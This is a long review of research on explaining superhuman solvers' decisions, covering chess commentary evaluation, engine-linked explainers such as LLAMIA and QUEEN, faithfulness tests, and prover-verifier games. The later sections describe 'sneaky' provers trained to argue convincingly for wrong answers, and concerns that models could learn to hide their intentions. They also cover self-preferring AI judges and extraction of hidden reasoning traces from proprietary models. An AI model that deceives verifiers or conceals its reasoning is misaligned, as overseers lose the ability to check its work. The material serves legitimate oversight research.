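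The two judges ranked three models in the same order, with Gemini's comments the most accurate, GPT-5.4's next and DeepSeek's last. But each judge found a lower error rate in its own model's comments than the other judge did. Gemini's comments had an error rate of 3.2% according to Gemini and 7.5% according to GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4's comments had an error rate of 12.8% according to Gemini and 9.5% according to GPT-5.4. These figures don't show whether the judges favour familiar writing or Gemini is better at judging chess.

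The same circularity affects a model that revises its own work. Cui and colleagues had the explainers criticise and rewrite the descriptions they had made from the engine's tree. The descriptions by o3 became more useful, raising o3's score as the player from 0.813 to 0.851. Those by gpt-oss-120b became worse, and o3's score with them fell from 0.795 to 0.678.

Language models and people may also benefit from different explanations. Cui and colleagues gave 30 university students puzzles from a chess book, some with the book's solution, some with a description by o3 and some with no help. The students scored 0.437 without help, 0.531 with the book's text and 0.513 with o3's, where perfect play would have scored 0.722. When o3 was the player, it scored higher with its own text (0.619) than with the book's (0.588). The difference between 0.531 and 0.513 is tiny compared with the differences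 between students, so this is only weak evidence that people and models need different explanations. The evidence that both kinds of text helped people is stronger. But each text described the puzzle being solved, so the study doesn't show whether the students learned anything they could use in another position.

### How far people agree with the checker

ACT-Eval also uses a language model as its judge, so Hebbar and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of people. Four club-level players, rated between 1800 and 2200 on Lichess, each assessed 50 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge 69% to 83% of the time and with one another 73% to 91%. Hebbar and colleagues conclude that the judge is within the range of human disagreement.

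That is generous, because the sample was chosen so that the judge had rejected 70% of the claims. The players agreed with 83% to 94% of the judge's rejections but only 14% to 57% of its acceptances. On this sample, a judge that rejected every claim would have agreed with at least some of the players more often than the real judge did.

The players disagreed with claims the judge had accepted, which also suggests that the models make more mistakes than the results table shows, even with tools. It is hard to say how many more, because the judge had accepted only about 15 of the claims, and the analysis counted a claim as wrong even if a player called it "mostly correct".

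The models writing with tools also used the same tools as the judge, so a mistake that no tool exposes could get past both. The comparison between comments written with and without tools would then be biased in favour of the tools, because the errors left when a model uses tools are the ones the judge is worst at finding.

For coverage, two of the players reviewed 25 comments. They judged the list of expert points complete in 92% and 88% of cases, though seeing the list first may have influenced them. They then marked which points each comment covered. Their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.73 and 0.75, and with each other's at 0.84. The players were more lenient, finding that the comments covered 41% to 47% of the points on average, compared with the judge's 33%. By their standard, the best model's coverage might be around 70% instead of 60.9%.

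Hebbar and colleagues suggest using the same approach in other fields where a program can verify some claims and experts can supply the rest, though they tested it only on chess. A physicist could use a simulator to check a claim about what a mirror does in a machine-made detector. Measuring coverage would be harder, because it requires a list of the important points from someone who already understands the answer. ACT-Eval has such lists only for moves that people played and then explained. If no expert has worked out a move's purpose, the tools could still reject false claims about the move, but nobody could tell whether the explanation included its purpose.

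## Does the explainer need playing strength, or a view inside the engine?

A language model that consults a chess engine through tools receives moves and evaluations as text, then has to work out which of them matter. It might choose better if it played well enough to find good moves on its own, or if it could see more of what the engine had computed. Two systems from autumn 2026, LLAMIA and QUEEN, connect a language model to a version of Leela Chess Zero. LLAMIA gives the language model part of the engine's internal state, and was compared with a twin that received only text. QUEEN also gives the language model access to the internal state, and was then trained until it played about as well as a grandmaster.

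### Thirty-two tokens from inside the engine

A language model first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. LLAMIA, the system in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, takes 1,024 numbers from the fourteenth of the 15 layers in the engine's network. A small network, the bridge, turns them into 32 lists, each the same length as a token's list. The language model reads these 32 "state tokens" along with ordinary text. To examine another move, it can play the move on its board and receive 32 tokens for the new position.

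The twin, LLAMIA-Verb, lacks the state tokens but is otherwise the same. Both models receive text listing the engine's top moves with their probabilities and values. The bridge first learned from five million positions to produce tokens that let the language model name the engine's preferred move. Both models then went through the same reinforcement learning on six chess tasks, including predicting human moves and commenting on whole games.

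GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rated the commentary on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Size of the language model | Engine's text only | Text and state tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 8 billion | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 14 billion | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The researchers call this gap the *verbalization debt*, the performance lost when an engine's knowledge is passed to a language model in words. It did not shrink as the language model grew, and the smallest model with state tokens beat the largest one without them. However, the models covered a narrow range, from 4 to 14 billion parameters. The much larger GPT-5.1, with the engine's text and no special training in chess, scored 0.55, so a more capable language model can apparently get a lot more out of the same text.

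The gap also varied by task. It was small for predicting the moves of human players (53% correct with state tokens and 45% without), because people often play one of the engine's top moves. It was largest for predicting which puzzles people like, because a list of good moves gives little indication of whether a puzzle is pretty. The correlation with players' votes was 0.52 with state tokens and 0.08 without.

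### Is the loss in the words?

*Verbalization debt* suggests that words are too narrow a channel for what the engine knows. *Beyond tokens* (2026), which discusses communication between language models, gives a version of this argument. If a model with internal state $h$ picks one token $y$ from a vocabulary $V$, the token can carry at most

$$I(h; y) \le \log_2 |V| \approx 15 \text{ to } 17 \text{ bits}$$

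of information about $h$. The alternatives that the model considered, their relative probabilities and its uncertainty are all lost.

This limit applies to a single token, though. The engine's replies in the LLAMIA experiment ran to about 150 tokens, which could carry more than 2,000 bits. The replies could have included the probability of every legal move, for example, but they listed only the top ones. The experiment therefore measures how much this text leaves out, and a better text might leave out less.

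LLAMIA's commentary is text, so whatever its readers gained from the state tokens could be put into words. The engine's text may have fallen short because a program wrote it in a fixed format, regardless of what the commentator would need. With the state tokens, the language model can use whatever is relevant to the sentence it is writing. An engine report with named features, like the concept scores that guide some other commentators, might close part of the gap between the engine's text and the state tokens, but the comparison did not include one.

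### Checking where the gain comes from

The state tokens might have helped just by giving the model more numbers to compute with, or the reinforcement learning might have done most of the work. The researchers tested this with several variants of the 14-billion-parameter model:

| What the language model receives | Commentary score |
|---|---|
| No engine, with reinforcement learning | 0.13 |
| Engine's text, no further training | 0.15 |
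| 32 tokens from a network that encodes only the board | 0.29 |
| Engine's text, with reinforcement learning | 0.40 |
| State tokens without the text | 0.73 |
| State tokens and the text | 0.75 |

The model in the third row is the most useful control. It had as many extra tokens as LLAMIA and the same reinforcement learning, but its tokens came from a network that represents positions without having learned to play. It did worse than the model with the engine's text. So the benefit comes from what the engine has computed about the position, and the text adds almost nothing once the model has that information.

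In another control, the researchers retrained LLAMIA with some of its 32 tokens swapped for tokens from unrelated positions. The score fell from 0.75 to 0.70 with four wrong tokens and to 0.63 with eight, the most they tried. That is still closer to 0.75 than to the text-only model's 0.40, though they describe the drop as a collapse towards that model. The drop shows that LLAMIA relies on what the tokens contain. A version with only 16 tokens, all correct, scored 0.73, so 24 correct tokens should have been plenty, and the drop probably came from the wrong information in the other eight.

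The score itself is a weaker point, partly because GPT-4o's rating was also the training reward for both models. LLAMIA may have become better at getting high ratings from GPT-4o as well as at chess commentary. GPT-4o saw the engine's lines, but it rated relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, with no separate rating for accuracy. The commentary also shared more word pairs with human commentary when the model had state tokens (58.0 against 33.2 on a scale to 100), though one description of the training includes this measure in the reward too. Some of the paper's other tables are inconsistent, with LLAMIA's correlation for puzzle difficulty given as 0.71 in one and 0.67 in another, but the commentary scores are the same throughout.

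### What readers got from it

The researchers also asked 12 chess players, all rated at least 1700, to compare the two models' comments on 15 positions. The players preferred LLAMIA's comment in 130 of the 180 comparisons (72.2%) and the text-only model's in 32, and had no preference in 18. The comparisons are far from independent, since they come from only 12 people and 15 positions, but the preference is clear.

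The players also rated each comment from 1 to 5. LLAMIA scored 4.20 for insight, against 2.50 for the text-only model, and 4.30 for accuracy, against 3.20. Insight improved more, but a 1.1-point difference in accuracy is large on a five-point scale. The ratings therefore don't support the clear division in the paper's main text, which calls the two models' accuracy comparable and concludes that text preserves what is happening on the board but loses why a move is strong.

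A third part of the study tested understanding. After reading a comment, players rated the position from −3 (Black is clearly winning) to +3 (White is clearly winning), and the researchers correlated these ratings with Stockfish's evaluation. In simple positions, the correlations were similar for readers of the two models' comments (0.82 and 0.79). In complex positions, the correlation was 0.69 for LLAMIA's readers, 0.28 for the text-only model's readers, and 0.15 for players who read no comment. Each level of complexity had only five positions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

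This is better evidence than a preference, because it shows that readers learned something true about the position. But it doesn't fit the idea that the text lost the information. The text given to both models included the engine's evaluation, and a comment that repeated it would have given readers the answer. The text-only model's comments failed to convey it.

The reason may be how the two models learned to use the engine. GPT-4o sorted 500 episodes per task into types of behaviour. In every task, the text-only model mostly adopted the engine's top move (62% to 76% of episodes). When LLAMIA wrote commentary, its most common approach (40%) was to play a different move, look at the engine's state in the new position and compare the two. This is how one would answer a learner who asks "why can't I just take the pawn?". The text-only model could have done the same by asking the engine about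 each position in turn, but its training did not lead it to do so.

Nobody tested whether LLAMIA's comments give the engine's own reasons. The model has access to part of the engine's computation, but its reward came from a judge who compared the commentary with a human transcript. A reason people commonly give for a move would score well even if it played no part in the engine's choice. Researchers could test the comments by shifting the engine's state along the direction of a known concept, as others did with AlphaZero, and seeing whether the comments change accordingly.

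### A model that plays like a grandmaster

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, set out to build an explainer that also finds the moves. QUEEN has about 4 billion parameters and combines Leela's network, which holds 64 lists of numbers, one for each square, with SmolLM3, a general language model of 3 billion parameters. LLAMIA reads a single layer of the engine, whereas QUEEN reads all of them. Between the layers of the language model, Bhaskar and colleagues inserted extra ones that look up information from the engine. If $d$ is the language model's internal state and $e$ is the engine's, each extra layer computes

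$$d \leftarrow d + \tanh(\alpha)\,\text{Attend}(d, e).$$

Attending lets the language model select the squares relevant to the next word. The number $\alpha$ starts at zero, so the extra layers do nothing at first, and training gradually increases their influence.

The new layers first had to learn to read the engine's state. They practised on questions that an ordinary program can answer, in four stages:

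1. where the pieces are now;
2. which moves, captures and checks are possible now;
3. where the pieces would be after one to eight given moves;
4. what would be possible in that later position.

At the end, QUEEN correctly answered 96% of the questions in the last category and at least 99% of the others, after rounding. The same group then trained it on 8,602 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model. Each explanation had a recommended move, a principal variation and a few paragraphs of prose. At this stage QUEEN had a rating of 1782.

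A variant that received a written list of the pieces instead of the engine's state and a variant that skipped the practice questions both ended up rated 514, the same as another model that lost all 32 of its games. A language model this small needed access to the engine's state to play well.

### Merging explanations of later positions

QUEEN's next improvement came from a procedure that resembles the construction of an endgame tablebase, where a program works out the value of a position from the values of the positions one move later. Bhaskar and colleagues apply the same step to explanations:

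1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves. If Stockfish considers all three to be mistakes, a program replaces the worst with Stockfish's choice.
2. The model explains the three positions that result, from the opponent's side.
3. If any of these explanations recommends a mistake, the procedure starts again from the position that the model got wrong. It gives up after five attempts.
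4. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three explanations into one for the starting position. Its instructions forbid it to add any analysis of its own.
5. A program compares the merged explanation's principal variation with the one the model first gave. It keeps the merged text only if Stockfish prefers the new line at the first move where the two differ.

The model then trains on the merged explanations, so that it learns to write them without looking ahead. In a sample of the resulting text from the paper, QUEEN considers the queen move Qc2, the pawn advance e4 and the quiet pawn move a3 for White. Suppose the explanations of the resulting positions value them at −0.54, +0.32 and 0.00 pawns for Black. The merging step has to choose Qc2, because it leaves Black worst off. The reason for rejecting e4 comes from the explanation of the position after it, in which Black exchanges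 pawns, attacks White's bishop with a knight and captures it.

Seven rounds raised the rating from 1782 to 2697, with intermediate ratings of 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434 and 2559. The median grandmaster on Lichess is rated 2730. Each rating comes from 32 games and has a standard error of roughly 60 points, so the one fall may be due to chance, but the overall gain of 915 points is too large for that.

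### Does stronger play make better explanations?

Bhaskar and colleagues argue that playing strength is an important prerequisite for explaining moves, because the quality of an explanation depends on the quality of the move it explains. They measure quality in three ways. Accuracy is the playing rating. Substantiation is how often the principal variation contains no mistakes, where a mistake is a move that lowers the expected score by 10 percentage points or more. They measured it on 1,000 positions from human games. Coherence is GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of the text from 1 to 5, with separate marks for the lines it discusses, its use of chess concepts and its fluency. The table shows the results.

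| System | Rating | First move sound | Whole line sound | Lines discussed | Use of concepts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 97.1% | 66.6% | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 63.0% | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 61.5% | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 73.6% | 47.1% | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1-4B (a small chess model) | 514 | 38.8% | – | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

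The claim is partly true by definition, because the first measure of quality is playing strength and the second also grades moves. A stronger player tends to score higher on both, even if it explains badly. These measures matter if the explainer has to choose the move, since a good argument for a blunder does harm. They matter less if an engine supplies the move and the explainer only has to say why it is good.

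QUEEN's lead also shrinks after the first move. When the first move was sound, the rest of the line was sound in about 69% of QUEEN's cases (66.6/97.1) and 71% of Sol's and Gemini's. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, the figures were 75% for QUEEN, 79% for Sol and 81% for Gemini. QUEEN's analyses are longer than Sol's, and if its principal variations are longer too, they have more moves that could be wrong. But these results provide no evidence that QUEEN is better at showing why a good move works once it has found one.

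Only the coherence scores grade the text itself. For the lines discussed, the three strongest players score about the same and the two weakest score clearly lower, so strength may help up to a point. For chess concepts, QUEEN scores lower than Luna, which is 875 points weaker. QUEEN's average is below 3, the judge's score for an explanation with serious false claims about themes or patterns that don't change the verdict.

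The sample explanation contains an error of this kind that a beginner could spot. It describes Black's knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", but no knight starts on f8.

Such errors survive training because nothing checks the statements about knights, outposts or weak squares, and the merging model has instructions not to correct anything. In every round, Stockfish checks the moves and a program discards explanations with worse lines, so seven rounds removed bad moves but left bad descriptions in place. Bhaskar and colleagues also note that false motifs can spread through the merging step. A program that lists attacked squares, like the ones other researchers use to check commentary, could filter out some of these false statements.

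### A judge that was also a competitor

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote QUEEN's first training examples, competed against QUEEN and judged both models' explanations. It gave its own the highest marks for concepts and fluency. In the earlier commentary tests, each of two judges also found fewer errors in its own model's comments than the other judge did. Sol's actual lead over QUEEN on concepts could therefore be smaller than 0.85 points.

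Self-preference can't easily account for all of it, because Sol also rated Gemini, a competitor's model, 0.54 above QUEEN. The judge was also told to overlook one kind of error by QUEEN, which receives a reflected board when Black is to move and sometimes calls light squares dark. A person who read that the dark squares around the king were weak, when the light ones were, would be badly misled. No people rated QUEEN's explanations, so how useful they are to a chess player is unknown.

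A better test of the claim would compare explanations from the eight versions of the model produced in successive rounds of training. The versions share one design but have ratings from 1782 to 2697, so the comparison would show how much playing strength adds to the explanations. Bhaskar and colleagues report ratings for all eight versions but coherence only for the last.

They also trained a variant that started from template explanations, built from named features in Stockfish's older evaluation, instead of Sol's text. It reached 2497 after three rounds, compared with 2346 for the main version, so strong play does not require a leading language model. Because the template describes computed features of the position, this variant might make fewer false claims about concepts, but its coherence scores are missing too.

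LLAMIA comes closer to separating playing strength from explanation. The text-only model solved 88.5% of a set of chess puzzles and LLAMIA solved 91.5%, but their commentary scored 0.40 and 0.75, respectively. Puzzles test only tactics, but the two models differ much less in playing ability than in commentary.

The researchers also connected the 14-billion-parameter LLAMIA to weaker versions of the engine:

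| Engine's rating without search | Commentary score |
|---|---|
| about 2000 | 0.52 |
| about 2200 | 0.62 |
| 2292 | 0.66 |
| about 2500 | 0.71 |
| about 2810 | 0.75 |

With the same language model, a stronger engine gave better commentary. But even with the weakest engine, LLAMIA scored 0.52, while the text-only model scored 0.40 with the strongest. The smaller, 4-billion-parameter LLAMIA also scored 0.52 with the strongest engine. In this range, a larger language model improved commentary about as much as a stronger engine did, and a view inside the engine helped more than adding 800 rating points to the engine's strength.

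The effect of engine strength may be smaller than it looks. The stronger networks are also larger, and the judge compared each comment with lines from the strongest one, so a comment based on a weaker engine's preferences could lose marks for disagreeing with those lines.

### Whose move is it?

QUEEN has a more basic limitation as an explainer of superhuman solvers, because it chooses its own move and explains that. Bhaskar and colleagues tested it on 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were almost as good as the best one. QUEEN chose the same move as Leela in 46.2% of them, another of Leela's top five in 39.1%, and a move outside the top five in 14.7%. They present this as a strength, since it shows that QUEEN does not just copy Leela's move and then justify it. But it also means that in 53.8% of these positions, a person who wanted to know why Leela preferred its move would get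 an argument for a different one.

The figure overstates how often the two disagree in general, because the test used only positions with several good moves, and they probably agree more often where one move is clearly best. Even when they agree, QUEEN may choose the move for different reasons. The disagreement also doesn't show that QUEEN's explanations describe how it chose its own moves, since a model can give a made-up explanation for those too.

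Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested whether the reasons in a model's explanation point to the move it chose. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, chose and explained moves in 200 endgame puzzles. Parfenova removed every mention of a move from the explanations, then asked other models to identify the recommended move from the position and the remaining text. On a subset of 50 puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B found the move 68% of the time from the full explanation, 7% from the explanation without moves, and 5% from the position alone. The reasons without the moves therefore barely helped it identify GPT-4.1-mini's choice.

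Llama is a poor chess player, and a stronger player might have recognised the move from the same reasons. When GPT-4.1-mini read its own stripped explanations, it recovered the move in 38% to 40% of cases, though it may have picked the same move from the position again. It found the puzzle's correct solution in only 6% to 9% of cases.

Another result, from pawn endings, bears on QUEEN's difficulty with concepts. Mentioning a typical idea, such as keeping one's king opposite the opponent's, made explanations more coherent but hardly more likely to be right. The chosen move could be recovered from the explanation 55% of the time with such a mention and 26% without. The move was correct 14% of the time with a mention and 11% without.

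An irrelevant explanation that sounds like chess can also be worse than none, at least for a language model. Parfenova had another model, Qwen2.5-32B, rank all the legal moves in chess puzzles. The correct move was in its top three 42% of the time when it saw only the position, but 26% when it was also given a short explanation from an unrelated puzzle, with references to moves and squares removed.

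Bhaskar and colleagues could adapt their method to explain an engine's move by always including it among the three moves whose consequences the model examines. The merging step would then show whether the engine's move comes out best in the model's analysis. If it does, the explanation contains a reason that the model can support with lines of play. If it doesn't, the model's analysis is not deep enough to justify the move, and the developers could discard the explanation.

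## Can a model be trained to make a solver's answers checkable?

QUEEN's training did not check what the model wrote about its moves. Developers could add such a check by having a second, weaker language model score each text, and rewarding the writer more when this reader accepts a right answer. The goal is *checkable* text, which a weaker reader accepts when its answer is right and rejects when its answer is wrong. Such a text need not give the solver's own reasons.

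### A prover, a verifier and a liar

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained models this way in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using a game that Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A *prover* writes a solution to a problem, and a smaller *verifier* scores how likely the answer is to be right. A prover trained only to get high scores would learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. So half of the time the researchers tell the same prover to be "sneaky" and argue for a wrong answer as convincingly as it can. They then train the verifier to reject these solutions.

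*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. A librarian lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, so the total is 42 + 126 = 168.

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 42 + 126 = 168, and a verifier checks only that each written calculation is correct. It will accept "3 × 42 = 126, so the answer is 126" because the multiplication is correct. This verifier is not *sound*, because it can accept a wrong answer. A stricter verifier might require a written calculation for every number, including the total. If the prover writes down 42 and 126 and then states 168 without showing the addition, this verifier rejects a right answer, so the pair is not *complete*. Both problems disappear if the prover always writes out the addition and the verifier always requires it.

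In symbols, let $\pi(x)$ be the prover's solution to problem $x$, and let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's score for a text $z$, from 0 to 1. Kim and Lee define the two properties as follows:

- Completeness: for every $x$, if $\pi(x)$ has the right answer, then $v(x,\pi(x)) = 1$.
- Soundness: for every $x$ and every text $z'$ with a wrong answer, $v(x,z') = 0$.

Kirchner and colleagues also require the prover to always be right. Neither group expects a real model to meet these definitions exactly, so in practice both look for a verifier that is hard to fool.

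### Eight rounds of school arithmetic

The OpenAI experiment used models from the GPT-4 family and school arithmetic word problems with known answers. In each round, the verifier learned to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds. Reinforcement learning then trained the prover to get higher scores from the verifier.

The most effective reward compared the score of each of the prover's attempts at a problem with their average. An attempt below the average earned −1, whether or not it was right. An attempt above the average earned the difference if the prover did its job and lost the same amount if it didn't. For example, a helpful prover earned 2 for a right solution that scored 2 above the average, and lost 2 for a wrong solution with the same score.

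A reward that put correctness first worked worse. The helpful and sneaky provers trained with it soon wrote in different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of the mistakes.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover took longer to find wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly, and its mistakes became harder to spot. In one late example, Tom and Jerry paint rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet and split the cost of the paint, which comes in 50-dollar gallons that each cover 400 square feet. The solution correctly adds up 1,150 square feet, and its only error is to divide this by 400 and get 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, it has them buy four gallons instead of three and pay 100 dollars each instead of 75.

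Kirchner and colleagues measured a model's size by the computing power used in its general training, before their experiments. Verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size gave similar results, but training became unstable when the verifier was one ten-thousandth of the prover's size. When asked for the age of a girl's father, one prover wrote several times that it would define some useful concepts, then concluded that he had paid 385 dollars.

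A verifier as large as the prover also failed, but differently. The prover solved problems well but wrote badly, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself. They also say that better training settings might have prevented the failures at both extremes.

### Forty-five seconds per solution

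Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions that are easy for a small verifier to check are also easy for people to check. They gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgments. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and got no feedback on their accuracy. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than guessing.

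For comparison, a prover was trained only to get right answers. Its solutions became longer and worked through each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than those the model wrote before this training.

The prover-verifier game prevented this decline. People's judgments of the helpful prover's solutions became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they were about as good as they had been for the original model, which had learned from mathematics written by people, even though the prover had become much better at arithmetic.

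This test included the helpful prover's honest mistakes but not the sneaky prover's deliberate ones, which Kirchner and colleagues had tested in an earlier pilot with ten people. In the pilot, people spotted the flaw less often in later rounds, so the texts that fooled better verifiers also fooled people more. But the participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, and practice or boredom may have affected the results. The evidence on whether people can resist a prover that tries to deceive them is therefore weak.

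The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than the one trained only for right answers, 60% against 80% according to Kim and Lee. This loss of accuracy is called the *legibility tax*, and Kirchner and colleagues thought their experiment might overstate it, because their prover had to work out its answer in the same text it showed the verifier, with nowhere to make rough notes. They suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training a second to turn the first model's notes into a proof. This would also avoid putting training pressure on the notes, since they feared such pressure might teach a model to hide its intentions.

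### A translator for a fixed solver

Kim and Lee tried this. They first train a solver to get right answers and then leave it alone. A separate *translator* receives the problem and the solver's solution $s$ and rewrites it as $\tau(s)$. A sneaky translator receives the right answer $y$ as well, so that it knows what to avoid, and writes $\tau'(s,y)$. The translators' shared reward is

$$R_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(v(x,\tau(s)),\,F)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(v(x,\tau'(s,y)),\,W)\big],$$

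where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over problems. $F$ is 1 if the translation ends in the solver's answer and 0 if it doesn't, and $W$ is 1 if the sneaky text ends in a wrong answer. The function $r$ gives any text that does its job more than any text that doesn't. Among texts that do their job, it gives more to those with higher scores from the verifier. The verifier's own reward is

$$R_V = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[l(v(x,\tau(s)),\,C) + l(v(x,\tau'(s,y)),\,C')\big],$$

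where $C$ and $C'$ are 1 if the answer in the respective text is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $l$ is a penalty that is zero only when the verifier's score matches.

In an equilibrium, the verifier first chooses a way of scoring, the translators respond as well as they can, and neither side could gain by changing. Kim and Lee then prove that at any equilibrium, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier and translator together are complete and sound. They also prove the converse, that any verifier and translator with these properties belong to an equilibrium.

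In the proof, the verifier incurs no penalty at equilibrium, because a perfect verifier would incur none. If it gave a positive score to any text with a wrong answer, the sneaky translator would switch to that text and the verifier would incur a penalty. It therefore gives every text with a wrong answer a score of zero. If the translator ever changed the solver's answer, it could get a higher reward by changing it back.

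The theorem is weaker than it looks because it puts no limit on what the verifier can do. A verifier that solves every problem itself and compares the answers is complete and sound whatever the translator writes, so the translation could be just the number 168. The game produces explanations only if the verifier is too weak to find the answers alone but strong enough to check them, and the theorem doesn't establish that such a verifier exists for a given kind of problem.

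### What the translator had to do

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters, as the starting point for both the solver and the translator. The verifier was Qwen2-1.5B, with 1.5 billion. They trained on 16,000 school arithmetic problems and ran eight rounds. For comparison, they also trained a single model with a version of the original game. On 1,024 new problems, the models scored as follows:

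| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for right answers | 57.0% |
| Translator, rewriting the solver's solutions | 56.9% |
| One model trained with the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and its accuracy differed from the solver's by one problem out of 1,024. Kim and Lee conclude that separating solving from translating removes the legibility tax.

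That is true, but almost unavoidable, because the translator's instructions include the solver's final answer and require the translator to end with it. A program that copied the solver's text would have scored 57.0%. When Kim and Lee call a translator faithful, they mean only that it gives the same answer as the solver, which it can do here without understanding the solution.

The experiment therefore has to show that the translations are easier to check than the originals, but the evidence for this is weak. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier improved. Kim and Lee also say that the translations generally became shorter and better structured. They acknowledge that they did not test the translations on people, and they don't report how often the verifier judged translations correctly.

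The paper's printed example is not encouraging. The solver's solution to the library problem includes the line 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the translator's version gives 42 books for yesterday and 126 for today, then "Answer: 168", without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's version has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. To find out which is right, a reader has to do the addition. Other translations may differ, but in this one the rewriting removed the step the reader most needed.

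The translator also has to rewrite the solver's wrong solutions, which make up 43% of the test solutions. A good explainer would make the mistakes easy to see. During training, however, a translation of a wrong solution lost 2 points if its score was below the average of the four attempts. If its score was above the average, it lost one point for each standard deviation above it, which with four attempts is always less than 2 points. So a translation that exposed the solver's mistake to the verifier lost more points than one that hid it well.

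The score of 22.3% probably exaggerates the legibility tax. The prover starts each round afresh in the original game. Here it started from a model that solved 9.6% of the problems, whereas OpenAI's starting model had already been trained on mathematics. Another possible cause, which Kim and Lee mention, is that their single model had no space for rough notes before writing its proof. The earlier gap of 20 percentage points is a better estimate, though it also comes from one dataset.

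Kim and Lee never tried a translator with a smaller base model than the solver's. Their translator started from a model that got only 9.6% of answers right by itself, but that model may have been better at arithmetic than this score, since the grader counted an answer only if the model put it in the required format. It is also uncertain whether the verifier was weaker than the solver. It was smaller but came out a year later, and Kim and Lee don't report how many of the problems it could solve.

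AI companies already use weaker models to summarize the reasoning of stronger ones, without this kind of training. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the reasoning summaries companies show users typically come from a cheaper, less capable model. The researchers recovered hidden reasoning from several Claude models and found it about five times as long as the summaries. One summary covered only the end of the reasoning, about how to format the answer, and contained no mathematics, so a verifier reading it would have nothing to check.

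### Problems without an answer key

Both experiments used problems with known answers to check the verifier's judgments during training. Research mathematics has no such set of answers, and a proof often has no final answer to compare.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained with expert grades instead of known answers. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a language model write proofs for them. Mathematicians graded a sample of the proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The researchers then trained a verifier to predict these grades and a prover to earn high grades from the verifier.

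At first the verifier could get full marks by giving the right grade and inventing a reason for it. So mathematicians also graded the verifier's criticisms, and a third model learned from these grades to check whether the faults the verifier reported were real. The average quality of the criticisms, as scored by this third model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. In the last two rounds of training, the models labelled new proofs without human involvement.

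Experts judged that the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 undergraduate Putnam competition. These problems are much harder than simple arithmetic word problems. But the same model writes and checks the proofs, so the verifier is no weaker than the prover, and there is no sneaky prover to test it. The experts assessed whether the proofs were correct, but not whether someone less able could easily check them.

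*LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label every step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language, then trained verifiers on these labels. These verifiers beat ones trained on human labels on four of five benchmarks, and they need Lean only during training. The researchers hope that such verifiers could help train models to write proofs that are too hard for people to check. The study did not test labels from a language model on the same proofs, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from Lean. Claude made the mistakes in the training data, and another solver may make different ones.

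### Other readers

A text that suits one verifier might not suit another. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues used several readers in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026). A "speaker" model writes out its reasoning, and a program cuts it off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Three "listener" models continue the reasoning from each cut, and the speaker earns a point whenever a listener reaches the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

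On a set of 3,259 logic puzzles, the original speaker got 32.6% right. Training with the listeners alone lowered this to 28.9%, which is another legibility tax. A single reward for both agreement and right answers gave 33.5%. When Sivakumaran and colleagues instead trained for agreement first and then for right answers, in a separate step that did not change the reasoning, the speaker reached 35.7%. Training only for right answers gave 38.3%, so separating the two goals reduced the tax but did not remove it.

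They also planted hints in the questions. After the two-step training, the speaker credited the hint in 70.1% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, up from 67.3%. This suggests that reasoning others can follow also reveals slightly more about why the model gave its answer. The listeners were about as capable as the speaker, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether weaker readers benefited.

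Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, did use weaker readers but only measured existing models. They gave parts of 12 models' reasoning to two small models, with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, and counted how often the small models could finish the problem.

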